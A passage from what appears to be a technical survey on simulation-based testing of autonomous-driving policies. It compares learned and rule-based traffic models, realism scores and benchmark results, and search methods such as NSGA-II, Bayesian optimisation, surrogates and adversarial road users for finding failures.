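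Because the model continues from its own output, small errors can build up, as they do in an imitation-learned policy. During training, Wu and colleagues sometimes replaced the correct token with a similar one, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions.

Hagedorn and colleagues built SMART into nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Every half-second, the network receives the current scene and the last second of history, and assigns each car a probability for each of 1,024 motion tokens. The simulator picks the most probable token and converts it to positions a tenth of a second apart, which the car follows until the next prediction. Always picking the top token makes a run repeatable, as s = f(x) requires, but removes the less common responses, which may be the dangerous ones. The cars also cannot react partway through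 a half-second step, during which the cut-in gap shrinks by 3.5 metres.

Diffusion models are the other main family. Training adds random noise to recorded trajectories and fits a network to predict that noise. The network can then generate a plausible trajectory by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion design called Nexus, which gives every car a separate noise level at every moment, low for the known past and high for the future. Each step removes some noise across the whole time window, outputs the frames that are now clean and adds new noisy frames at the end. If the ego vehicle has done something unexpected, the simulator overwrites its entry with its true position at a low noise level, and later steps adapt the other cars' unfinished futures to it.

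### How realism is scored

The standard score comes from the Waymo challenge, which defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour rather than exactly imitating one recorded future, because many futures could have followed from the same scene. *ECoSim* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the traffic model starts from a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The evaluator then uses the 32 versions to build a histogram for each of nine features, such as speed and distance to the nearest object.

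The score depends on how much probability the histogram assigns to what really happened. If 8 of the 32 versions put a car's speed in the same bin as the recorded speed, the likelihood is 0.25 and its negative logarithm is 1.39. If only one does, the likelihood falls to 0.03 and the negative logarithm rises to 3.47, which is worse. The evaluator averages over time and road users, then combines the nine features into one weighted score, where higher is better. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more than distance because they are safety-critical failures.

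Hagedorn and colleagues report a score of 0.62 for IDM and 0.76 for SMART. The component for following the road layout differs most, rising from 0.56 to 0.86. The component for interaction between road users, which matters more to a tester, rises only from 0.72 to 0.80, and the component for speed and acceleration is 0.48 for both. Newer models have similar scores. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports scores between 0.773 and 0.787 for nine learned models.

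A high realism score does not guarantee competent driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a version of SMART with drivers trained by reinforcement learning among copies of themselves. SMART had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often. The official score also covers only selected road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds the rates of collisions and other abnormal events for the whole scene.

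### The same policies in IDM and SMART traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues measured how much the traffic model changes a policy's results. They ran 13 driving policies and a replay of the recorded human drive in nuPlan, first among IDM cars and then among SMART cars. Each run lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100. The score rises with progress, comfort and a safe time to collision, and drops to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

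The Val14 test set has 1,090 scenarios, most of them fairly easy. The Test14-hard set has 280, chosen because PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based policy, had scored worst on them. The table shows the average change in score when SMART traffic replaces IDM traffic. "Hybrid" policies combine a learned component with hand-written rules.

| Type of policy | Number tested | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
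| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Imitation-learned | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Nearly every policy did worse among cars controlled by SMART. Imitation-learned policies lost most on the easier set, Val14, while policies with hand-written rules lost most on the harder one, Test14-hard. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that fixed rules stabilise routine driving but cope less well with negotiation. The evidence for this split is thinner than the evidence for the general fall, since only two policies were purely rule-based and they behaved differently. One lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on Test14-hard, while the other lost 4 and 2.

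CaRL, the only policy trained by reinforcement learning, scored highest on both sets in SMART traffic, with 90 and 82 points, and led PDM-Closed by 8 points on the harder set. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this result largely to closed-loop training, in which a policy's actions affect the situations it then learns from. With only one such policy, they could not separate the effect of closed-loop training from that of CaRL's other features.

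Some scores rose among SMART cars. Ten of the 13 policies did better in Val14's lane-change scenarios, and a policy that drives by the IDM rule gained 12 points when passing pick-up and drop-off areas. When both the ego vehicle and the traffic follow IDM, neither accounts for the other until they share a lane, and then it may be too late. IDM traffic can therefore make a policy look worse as well as better.

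The largest changes came in a third test, which used 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a benchmark that adds cars to real scenes. Ten scenarios were set at each of three traffic densities. The scores for eight of the policies follow, with IDM traffic first and SMART traffic second.

| Policy | Type | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
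| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP | hybrid | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| GC-PGP | imitation | 27 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanCNN | imitation | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | reinforcement | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

In dense traffic the rule-based policies lost 10 and 16 points, often because they did not change lane, while GC-PGP and PlanCNN fell from 61 to zero. A tester who used only IDM traffic would have rated those two about equal to the rule-based policies. CaRL lost 37 points. It was trained among IDM cars, so this looks like the weakness that testers fear in a policy trained only with accommodating drivers.

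Hagedorn and colleagues describe this as a tipping point for learned policies, with two exceptions: Diffusion Planner improved in dense traffic, and DTPP lost 49 points even though it is partly rule-based. Each density had ten scenarios, so a single run can change a score by up to 10 points. Hagedorn and colleagues also report that a safe lane change was often impossible at high density, so some of the lost points may reflect the task rather than the policies. SMART, the traffic model, was trained on ordinary nuPlan traffic, so the artificially crowded roads differed from its training data as well as from that of the policies.

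Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, used the same SMART traffic to test their own policy, BIBeR, which estimates how other drivers will respond to its moves. They compared it with SPDM, which generates the same candidate paths but assumes every other car will keep a constant velocity. On the 30 lane changes, SPDM scored higher in IDM traffic (84.1 points to 81.2), and BIBeR scored higher in SMART traffic (70.0 to 63.4). Estimating other drivers' reactions improved the score only when those drivers reacted to more than the car ahead. Distelzweig also co-authored the Hagedorn study, so this is not independent confirmation.

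### A different learned model, the opposite result

Peng and colleagues also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned model, but theirs uses diffusion. Several policies appear in both studies on Test14-hard, and their scores agree to within about 1 point in IDM traffic but differ by more in learned traffic.

| Policy on Test14-hard | IDM → SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | IDM → diffusion (Peng and colleagues) |
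|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (hybrid) | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 → 41 | 43 → 46 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by 6 in diffusion traffic. Peng and colleagues take their result as evidence that simple IDM traffic makes rule-based policies look better than they are and that more realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned ones.

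The top row suggests another explanation. A recorded drive cannot adapt, so it should score well only if the surrounding traffic stays close to the recording. It scores 86 among the diffusion cars and 64 among the SMART cars. One likely reason is that only some cars in nuPlan-R are reactive. At each step the simulator ranks the surrounding cars by distance from the ego vehicle, relative speed and difference in heading. The diffusion model controls the top few, and the rest replay their recorded motion. Policies that learned to imitate recorded drives may benefit from traffic that still largely follows the recordings. Peng and colleagues did not test this, and neither study can show which traffic model is closer to how people would have responded.

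### Hidden failures and manufactured ones

If simulated drivers give way more readily than people do, the search misses real failures. In the cut-in, it misses every failure at gaps between 9.9 and 11.1 metres when the simulated driver yields, and slightly more when that driver is an IDM car. Adding runs does not help, because those gaps are safe in that traffic.

A faulty model can also produce collisions that real drivers would not have caused. If it makes cars brake at 4 metres per second squared for no reason just after merging, the policy appears to fail at every gap between 11.1 and 27.6 metres. Real drivers do sometimes brake after merging, so the tester has to find out how often and why.

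Pourkeshavarz and colleagues measured how often learned traffic models fail when an external policy drives the ego vehicle in nuPlan and the traffic model controls all other road users. They compared Nexus with their own AutoWorld, a diffusion model that also receives a lidar-based forecast of which space around the ego vehicle will be occupied.

| Outside policy | Traffic model | Ego vehicle hits another road user | Other road users hit each other |
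|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Nexus | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Rule-based | AutoWorld | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| Learned | Nexus | 38.3% | 27.2% |
| Learned | AutoWorld | 13.1% | 11.3% |

The last column is the most informative because it covers crashes that don't involve the ego vehicle. Human drivers crash far less often than this. If simulated drivers hit each other this often, they presumably also cause some of the collisions with the ego vehicle. AutoWorld has much lower rates than Nexus, but they are still high for a tester who wants to attribute collisions to the policy.

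Peng and colleagues give a far lower figure for Nexus, 1.75% for collisions involving the ego vehicle. Their setup differs, and part of the gap may come from how collisions are counted. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports that with Nexus, on one dataset, 1.4% of vehicles collided but 43% of scenes contained a collision. Only 32% of those scenes had no collisions, off-road driving or physically impossible motion. The rate per scene is more useful to a tester, because one badly driven vehicle is enough to spoil a run.

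Searching worsens the problem of failures caused by unrealistic traffic, because a defect in the traffic model may be easier to find than a defect in the policy. Discarding runs in which simulated drivers hit each other or leave the road removes some of these failures, but not those in which a simulated driver suddenly swerves into the ego vehicle. Training a traffic model until it never collides is also risky, because people do crash, and a model that avoids every collision may do so by yielding too much, which would hide the policy's failures.

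### Testing whether the traffic responds as people would

A recording shows how drivers responded to what the ego vehicle did, but not how they would have responded if it had braked a second later. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of counterfactual validity among the requirements that earlier surveys failed to address. The realism score doesn't test this validity, because it compares simulated futures with the one that followed from the ego vehicle's recorded behaviour.

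ReactSim-Bench makes the ego vehicle depart from the log and counts collisions and dangerously short times to collision. The results did not follow the realism ranking. CAT-K, a refined version of SMART, scored better than SMART on realism but reacted slightly worse. Such a test can expose traffic that creates false failures by running into the ego vehicle. It does little to detect traffic that hides the driving policy's mistakes, since traffic that always gives way would get a perfect result.

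Comparing how real and simulated encounters unfold can catch both. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, measured time to collision and relative speed at the start and end of a driver's speed adjustment, and the adjustment's duration. They compared the distributions of these five quantities with real ones at an intersection, using a divergence that is zero when two distributions match. Their model and SMART had almost the same average position error, 0.57 and 0.59 metres, but the divergence for relative speed at the end of the adjustment was 0.028 for their model and 0.214 for SMART. A simulated car can therefore follow nearly the right path while responding unrealistically to others. The size of the gap may be exaggerated, since SMART ran with placeholder map data.

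Most traffic models give each simulated driver the position of every nearby car, including those behind a building or a lorry. When Hu and colleagues removed these hidden cars from the input, the divergence for adjustment time in obstructed encounters fell from 0.646 to 0.317. A simulated driver who brakes for a car that no person could have seen is another source of hidden failures.

These comparisons still rely on encounters that occurred naturally. If drivers pull out mostly in front of people who look ready to slow down, the data will contain a lot of yielding, and a model fitted to that data may yield just as much to a policy that pulls out in front of anyone.

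Human judgement offers some evidence about responses that no one recorded. *ReactDrive* (2026) presents a model that generates video of traffic. In a blind test, participants saw pairs of videos with the same history and ego manoeuvre, and preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of comparisons. This shows that its traffic looks more plausible than the alternatives, but not that real drivers would brake as early or as hard.

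Distelzweig and colleagues provide a more indirect check, using a network trained to predict human driving. If simulated traffic resembles human driving, the network should predict it well. Over a tenth of a second, the network was less accurate than assuming constant velocity in both IDM and SMART traffic, but the gap was smaller with SMART. This fits the view that SMART drives more like humans than IDM does, although a tenth of a second is too short to show whether a driver will yield.

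A direct test would confront real drivers with the same manoeuvre many times, which is one reason to compare simulated failures with real vehicles. Without such a test, a tester can repeat the search in several traffic models and see which failures persist. In the cut-in, gaps below 9.9 metres end in a collision with all three simulated drivers, so the policy needs fixing there whichever of them is most realistic. Between 9.9 and 27.6 metres, the outcome depends on what people do after cutting in, which only data on real drivers can show.

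## Searching over scenario parameters

The simplest searches describe a scenario by a short list of numbers that stay fixed throughout the run. For the cut-in, these might be the starting gap, the other car's speed and the time it takes to change lane. The algorithm picks values, the simulator runs the scenario, and the algorithm uses the resulting score to decide what to try next. In the examples below, the score is the robustness of the no-collision requirement, so the search succeeds once the score falls below zero.

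The parameter lists are usually short. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used three parameters for a pedestrian crossing the road, four for a cut-in and about ten for a motorway lane change among several cars.

### Ranges and constraints

Every parameter needs a range, and the ranges limit which failures the search can find. If the starting gap in the cut-in is limited to 12 metres or more, no search will find a collision with a car that holds its speed, because those collisions all happen at starting gaps below 11.1 metres. Testers take ranges from recorded traffic, expert advice, earlier studies or trial runs.

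Some combinations of parameter values make no sense even when each value is within its range, so testers add constraints. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) described scenarios for an emergency braking system with nine variables. Precipitation, fog, visibility and road shape took values from fixed lists. The car's speed was continuous, as were the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. One constraint set visibility to its maximum of 300 metres whenever there was no fog, and others tied the pedestrian's starting area to the shape of the road.

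Testers also want to exclude starts from which no policy could avoid a collision. Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021), in *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, derived a limit of this kind for an adaptive cruise control. They assume that both cars brake as hard as they can from the start, and reject a gap g if

v_e² / (2·b_e) − v_o² / (2·b_o) ≥ g,

where v and b are the speed and hardest braking of the ego vehicle (e) and the other car (o). If both cars in the cut-in can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the left side is 52.1 − 27 = 25.1 metres, and the search would discard every gap up to that length.

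That limit suits Favrin and colleagues' problem, in which the search also controls how the front car brakes, but it is far too strict for a cut-in by a car that holds its speed. In that case, an ego vehicle that brakes at once loses only the 4.1 metres of gap calculated earlier, so it can avoid a collision from any larger gap. The limit would exclude every failure between 4.1 and 11.1 metres, which are the ones caused by the policy's one-second delay. The examples below use a range of 5 to 40 metres.

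The search may still propose lists that break a constraint. Favrin and colleagues replace such a list with the nearest permitted one. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues create new scenarios using steps designed to respect the constraints, and move any number that leaves its range back to the limit it crossed.

### Random and Latin hypercube sampling

Random sampling draws each number uniformly from its range, without using earlier results. In the cut-in, collisions occur in 6.1 metres of the 35-metre range from 5 to 40 metres, or about 17% of it. Random sampling therefore takes about six runs on average to find a collision, and ten runs have an 85% chance of finding at least one.

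Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs more evenly. For ten runs, it divides each parameter's range into ten equal slices and samples each slice once, combining the slices of different parameters at random. The lowest slice of the starting gap covers 5 to 8.5 metres, where every gap leads to a collision, so ten runs are certain to find one. But this guarantee applies to one parameter at a time. If a collision requires a short gap, a slow car and a late lane change together, the ten runs may never combine them.

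Both methods need many more runs when a failure depends on several parameters at once. If a failure requires each of four parameters to lie in a particular tenth of its range, about one random run in 10,000 will fail. At 30 seconds a run, which is about what CARLA took in Sorokin and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, 10,000 runs take 83 hours.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios and builds new scenarios from the best ones. Here is one generation for the cut-in scenario, with a population of three and the other car holding its speed.

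1. **Evaluate.** The simulator runs starting gaps of 30, 20 and 14 metres, which cost 18.9, 8.9 and 2.9.
2. **Select.** The algorithm draws two scenarios at random and keeps the cheaper one as a parent. Suppose that repeating this gives 20 and 14 as parents.
3. **Cross over.** It mixes the parents' numbers to produce two children, say 19.7 and 14.3 metres, which cost 8.6 and 3.2.
4. **Mutate.** It makes a small random change to a scenario. A change of −3.5 metres to the best gap, 14, gives 10.5, which costs −0.6. This is a collision, so the search has found a counterexample.
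5. **Keep the best.** Of the six scenarios, 10.5, 14 and 14.3 metres survive into the next generation.

The evolutionary search took six runs, no better than the average for random sampling. Evolution helps when failures are rarer and the objective being minimized falls steadily as scenarios get closer to failure, because each generation can then start closer than the last.

Testers often use NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that handles several costs without adding them together. One scenario dominates another if it is no worse on any cost and better on at least one. Suppose the search also varies the other car's speed, and the tester wants dangerous cut-ins with as small a speed difference as possible. With the other car at 15 metres per second, a 20-metre gap has a robustness of 1.7 and a 25-metre gap has 6.7, so the shorter gap dominates. With the other car at 18 metres per second,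 a 20-metre gap has a robustness of 8.9, which is worse for the search, but the speed difference falls from 10 to 7. Neither 20-metre scenario dominates the other, so NSGA-II treats them as equally good.

At the end of each generation, NSGA-II sorts all the scenarios into fronts. The best front contains those that no other scenario dominates, the next contains those dominated only by scenarios in the best front, and so on. It then fills the new population from the best front down. If only part of a front fits, it keeps the scenarios whose costs differ most from their neighbours', so that the population doesn't fill up with near-copies of one failure.

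### Emergency braking for pedestrians

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used NSGA-II to test an industrial system that detects pedestrians with a camera and brakes for them. A run counted as a failure if the system detected a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty, the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the sensor's field of view, and the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. Each run took 1.2 minutes on average, so a 24-hour search with a population of 100 completed only about 22 generations.

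To make better use of the time, they combined the search with a decision tree, which splits the scenarios by one variable at a time into groups that mostly fail or mostly pass. After every five generations, they fitted a new tree to all the runs so far and continued the search only in groups where more than half of the scenarios had failed. In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were failures. The failure rate was 69% among those with a pedestrian moving at 7.2 km/h or more, at an angle below 218.6 degrees, on a bend with a radius of at least 10 metres.

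Over 15 searches of 24 hours each, the version with trees found 731 distinct failures and plain NSGA-II found 411. The trees also helped engineers by showing that bends were dangerous, because pedestrians enter the camera's view late there. Bends were missing from the early results, which led the team to find an error in the system's time-to-collision output that had caused some collisions to count as safe.

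The pedestrian in these tests walked in a straight line whatever the car did, which makes the search easier than it would be with reactive road users.

### Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it puts more computation into choosing each run. It starts with a few sampled scenarios and fits a Gaussian process to their costs. This is a statistical model that gives every untested scenario a predicted cost μ and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the scenarios already tested. One common rule is to run whichever scenario has the lowest value of

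μ − κ·σ,

then add the result and fit the model again. A larger κ sends the search to less explored scenarios.

A model fitted to results at gaps of 20 and 30 metres might predict an objective value of 13.9 at 25 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 3 at 14 metres, with an uncertainty of 4. Subtracting κ = 2 times the uncertainty gives 12.9 and −5, and the search tries 14 metres next because its result is lower. If repeated runs of the same scenario give different objective values, the tester has to set the model to treat them as noisy.

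The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest objective values, fits the distribution to them and draws again. For example, a batch might contain gaps of 38, 30, 26, 20, 17 and 14 metres. If the algorithm keeps the half with gaps of 20, 17 and 14 metres, their mean is 17 metres and their standard deviation is 2.4 metres, so it draws the next batch from a normal distribution with those values.

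A distribution fitted this way can become too narrow before it reaches a failure. In a large batch, keeping the lower half of a normal distribution lowers the mean by 0.8 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation by 40%. Starting from 17 metres, the mean would settle at about 12.1, just short of the first collision at 11.1. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation prevents this. With a minimum of 2 metres, the mean passes 11.1 after four more rounds. The method is also useful for importance sampling, which estimates how often rare failures occur.

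### Surrogate models

A Gaussian process is one example of a surrogate, a model that predicts the simulator's output with less computation. Neural networks and decision trees can also serve as surrogates. Some tools search the surrogate itself. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ARIsTEO, which looks for failures in the surrogate and then checks them in the original model. If the original model does not reproduce a failure, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again.

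A surrogate can also save simulations during an ordinary evolutionary search. Sorokin and colleagues tested an existing method that predicts a scenario's cost with a margin of error. If the whole predicted range counts as a pass, or the whole range counts as a fail, the search uses the prediction instead of running the simulation. In the cut-in, the search would skip the simulation for a predicted cost of 15 ± 3 but run it for 2 ± 3, because that range includes both passing and failing values.

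The surrogate has to learn the combined behaviour of the policy, the vehicle and the traffic, often from only a few hundred runs. The search may skip real failures where the surrogate's predictions are wrong.

### Switching between a fast and a slow simulator

SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues' framework, uses two simulators and learns when the fast one can replace the slow one, rather than predicting the policy's behaviour. The fast simulator gives the driving system the true positions of other road users and simplifies vehicle motion. The slow one models the physics, and in some cases the sensors, in much more detail. Fast runs took about a quarter to half as long as slow ones.

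Before the search, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether they give the same pass-or-fail result. It then trains a classifier to predict the probability of agreement from a scenario's parameters. During the search, NSGA-II generates scenarios as usual. SimFusion runs each one in the fast simulator if the predicted probability is above 0.8, and in the slow one otherwise. A failure in the fast simulator counts only if it also occurs in the slow one.

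Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving systems that universities also run on real vehicles, neither of which is an end-to-end learned policy. They tested Autoware Mini, a compact version of an open-source driving system, in scenarios with a crossing pedestrian and a cut-in. They used a motorway lane change to test FrenetiX, a motion planner that samples possible trajectories and picks one.

On 592 scenarios run in both simulators, the verdicts agreed 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe runs, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. For each system, the slow simulator confirmed fewer than 10% of the fast simulator's failures, and the fast one found at most about a quarter of the slow one's. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures, although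 its text says the opposite.

The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search. Each search lasted 2.5 to 6 hours, depending on the scenario, and Sorokin and colleagues ran every method six times.

| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | Slow simulator with surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
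| Motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching with the slow simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. It also ran 31% fewer slow simulations than that slow-only search. These failures include near misses, such as a time to collision below half a second in the cut-in scenario.

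Much of the gain seems to come from mixing the simulators at all, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier's learned choice between them. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. If the 22% applies to the results in the table, random switching would find about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, still more than twice as many as the slow simulator alone. Speed does not explain the cut-in result, because SimFusion ran fewer tests there than the slow-only search, 305 against 320, but 58% of them failed instead of 40%.

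Collecting the paired Autoware Mini runs needed to train the classifier took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the surrogate method's 99.

SimFusion also misses failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario. A pass in the fast simulator is good enough for deciding where to search next, but it is weak evidence that the policy handles the scenario safely.

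### Tool competitions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because, as Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) point out, existing methods use different scenario spaces, simulators and driving systems. They offer a common framework built on CARLA to address this. Competitions avoid the problem by giving every tool the same task.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify hybrid systems. Its 2026 falsification category had eight tools, and its models included a car's automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a pacemaker and an aircraft. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The inputs are signals such as throttle and brake, but one version of the task divides them into a fixed number of constant segments, so the search again chooses a list of numbers.

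In that version, uniform random sampling violated 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten trials. For nine of those 15, it needed fewer than 50 simulations on average. It never violated eight others, which left room for the guided tools to do better. One of the eight requires the car with the automatic transmission to stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling probably fails because violating this requirement takes high throttle and low brake in every segment. ForeSee, which searches the parts of a formula separately to avoid the scale problem, succeeded in eight of the ten trials, after about 470 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which asks a large language model to propose inputs, succeeded on its first simulation in all ten.

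GLLMPro found a violation of one requirement for a line of cars in only seven of ten trials, while random sampling found one every time. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner because every tool had strengths and weaknesses. The comparison is uneven because some teams tuned their tools for each requirement. The ATheNA team, for example, wrote extra cost functions by hand after studying how each model worked.

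*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes that year's competition at the International Workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT), in which three tools generated roads to make a simulated car leave its lane. Either BeamNG.AI, a rule-based driver, or Dave-2, a neural network that drives from camera images, drove the car. Each tool ran six searches per driver, with three hours for each search. The organisers ranked the tools by the diversity of the failures they found, measured from features of the road and of the driving.

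| Tool | Failures per search, rule-based driver | Failures per search, learned driver | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 3.0 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found by far the most failures of the rule-based driver but ranked last, because many of them were alike. CRAG found the fewest failures of that driver and the most of the learned one, so a tool's success on one policy does not reliably predict its success on another. The counts cannot be used to judge which driver is safer, because the two had different speed limits and thresholds for leaving the lane.

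In the later editions, tools selected or ordered existing tests instead of generating new ones. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues compared one test-selection tool with a random baseline. The 2026 task was to order tests so that failures appear early, and again there was one entrant. In *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026) describe how their tool predicts each road's probability of failure from its curvature, angles and length, much as a surrogate would.

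*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) scored each test ordering from 0 to 1, with higher scores when failing tests came earlier. The tool averaged 0.79 and random ordering 0.50. But the tool's average covers only the 5,941 sets of tests it ordered and excludes the 35,659 on which it broke down, while random ordering worked on every set.

### What reactive traffic does to the search

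When the other car holds its speed, shortening the gap by a metre always lowers the cost by 1. This may not hold when the other car reacts to the ego vehicle. Suppose the other driver merges only if the gap is at least 10 metres, and otherwise waits for the ego vehicle to pass. Suppose also that the tester uses the two-stage objective described earlier, with a constant of 100 for runs without a cut-in.

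| Starting gap (m) | Other driver | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | merges | 2.9 |
| 10.5 | merges | −0.6 |
| 9.5 | waits | over 100 |

Collisions now occur only between 10 and 11.1 metres, about 3% of the range, and random sampling needs about 32 runs on average to find one. The mutation from 14 to 10.5 metres still finds a collision. A mutation to 9.5 metres is half a metre outside the collision range, but the search ranks it below every run with a cut-in and discards it.

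A learned traffic model may have many such thresholds. SMART chooses a new movement for each car every half-second, and each choice depends on the scene that the earlier ones produced. Changing the starting gap by a few centimetres can change one of these choices, and the rest of the run may then differ. The cost function then has smooth stretches separated by sudden jumps.

Jumps in cost affect some methods more than others. A standard Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar costs, so its predictions are least reliable near a threshold, which may be where the failures are. Part-X, one of the methods in ARCH-COMP, divides the space into regions and fits a separate model in each, so it needs the cost to be smooth only locally. The cross-entropy method works poorly when its best scenarios fall into two groups, such as merging just ahead and merging just behind, because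 a single normal distribution fitted to both is centred between them, where there may be no failures. Evolutionary search is less affected because it only compares costs and does not assume they vary smoothly, but its mutations help only if a small change usually has a small effect.

There is little direct evidence of how much harder this makes the search. The SBFT competitions involved no other traffic, and Sorokin and colleagues do not report whether the surrounding cars in their scenarios reacted. The nearest case in ARCH-COMP is a line of five cars in which the search controls the front car and the other four follow by a fixed rule. Random sampling found violations of four of the six requirements in every trial, so reacting cars do not always make failures hard to find. But those cars only follow one another and never have to decide who goes first.

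Reactive traffic also limits what the search controls. The scenario parameters set up the interaction, but the traffic model determines how it continues. If the model never makes a merging car brake, the search can't find the collisions that such braking would cause, whatever starting gap it tries.

Testers can also search over settings of the traffic model, such as the time headway in IDM or the delay before a lane change. Sorokin and colleagues' motorway scenario includes a seed from 0 to 99 that changes how the other cars behave. Seeds add variety, but nearby seeds need not produce similar behaviour, so even a guided search samples that dimension at random.

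### When random sampling is as good

Random sampling is hard to improve on when failures are common. If 5% of scenarios fail, it needs 20 runs on average to find a failure, which is fewer than many guided searches use for their first population. It is also competitive when the objective function is flat, or so irregular that the result of one run does little to predict the results of similar scenarios. Because the runs are independent, a tester with 100 computers can run 100 scenarios at once, whereas an evolutionary search has to wait for each generation to finish.

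Search can also produce varied tests. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of generating software test data to cover a two-dimensional space of features. Hill climbing, which keeps making small changes that improve the result, covered the space best, but random sampling did surprisingly well. The paper warns against using a genetic algorithm by default.

Guided search helps more when the tester wants the full range of trade-offs between two goals. *TESTNAV* (2026) searched for combinations of input perturbations that degrade performance most while changing the input least. Where there were many good trade-offs, a dominance-based search scored 0.704 for how quickly it found them, compared with 0.510 for random sampling and 0.557 for a greedy search.

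The driving results are limited evidence for guided search because they don't show how much the evolutionary search itself contributed. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared two versions of NSGA-II, and Sorokin and colleagues used NSGA-II in every method they tested. Neither comparison included purely random scenarios with the same time budget.

A tester can start with a few hundred random or Latin hypercube runs to see whether a guided search is needed. If many runs fail, it may not be. If few or none do, the runs can serve as the first population of an evolutionary search or as training data for a surrogate. Uniform random runs also give an unbiased estimate of the share of the parameter space that fails, which a guided search cannot give directly because it concentrates on failures.

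## Searching over other road users' actions step by step

With a starting gap of 15 metres, the cut-in ends with 3.9 metres to spare if the other car holds its speed. The other car could still cause a collision by braking after it merges, but there are many ways to brake, and a short list of scenario parameters covers few of them. The search can instead control the other car throughout the run. It sets the car's acceleration for half a second at a time, using the ego vehicle's response to select the next value. The other car is then an adversary, meaning a road user whose behaviour the search controls to cause a failure.

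Testers usually treat this search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. At each step, the state s_t is the whole scene and the action x_t is the disturbance, such as the other car's acceleration. The simulator computes the next state, including the driving policy's response, and that state depends only on s_t and x_t. Each step also gives a reward, and the aim is to find the actions with the largest total reward, which is what reinforcement learning algorithms do. The adversary that chooses these actions learns, while the driving policy is a fixed part of its environment.

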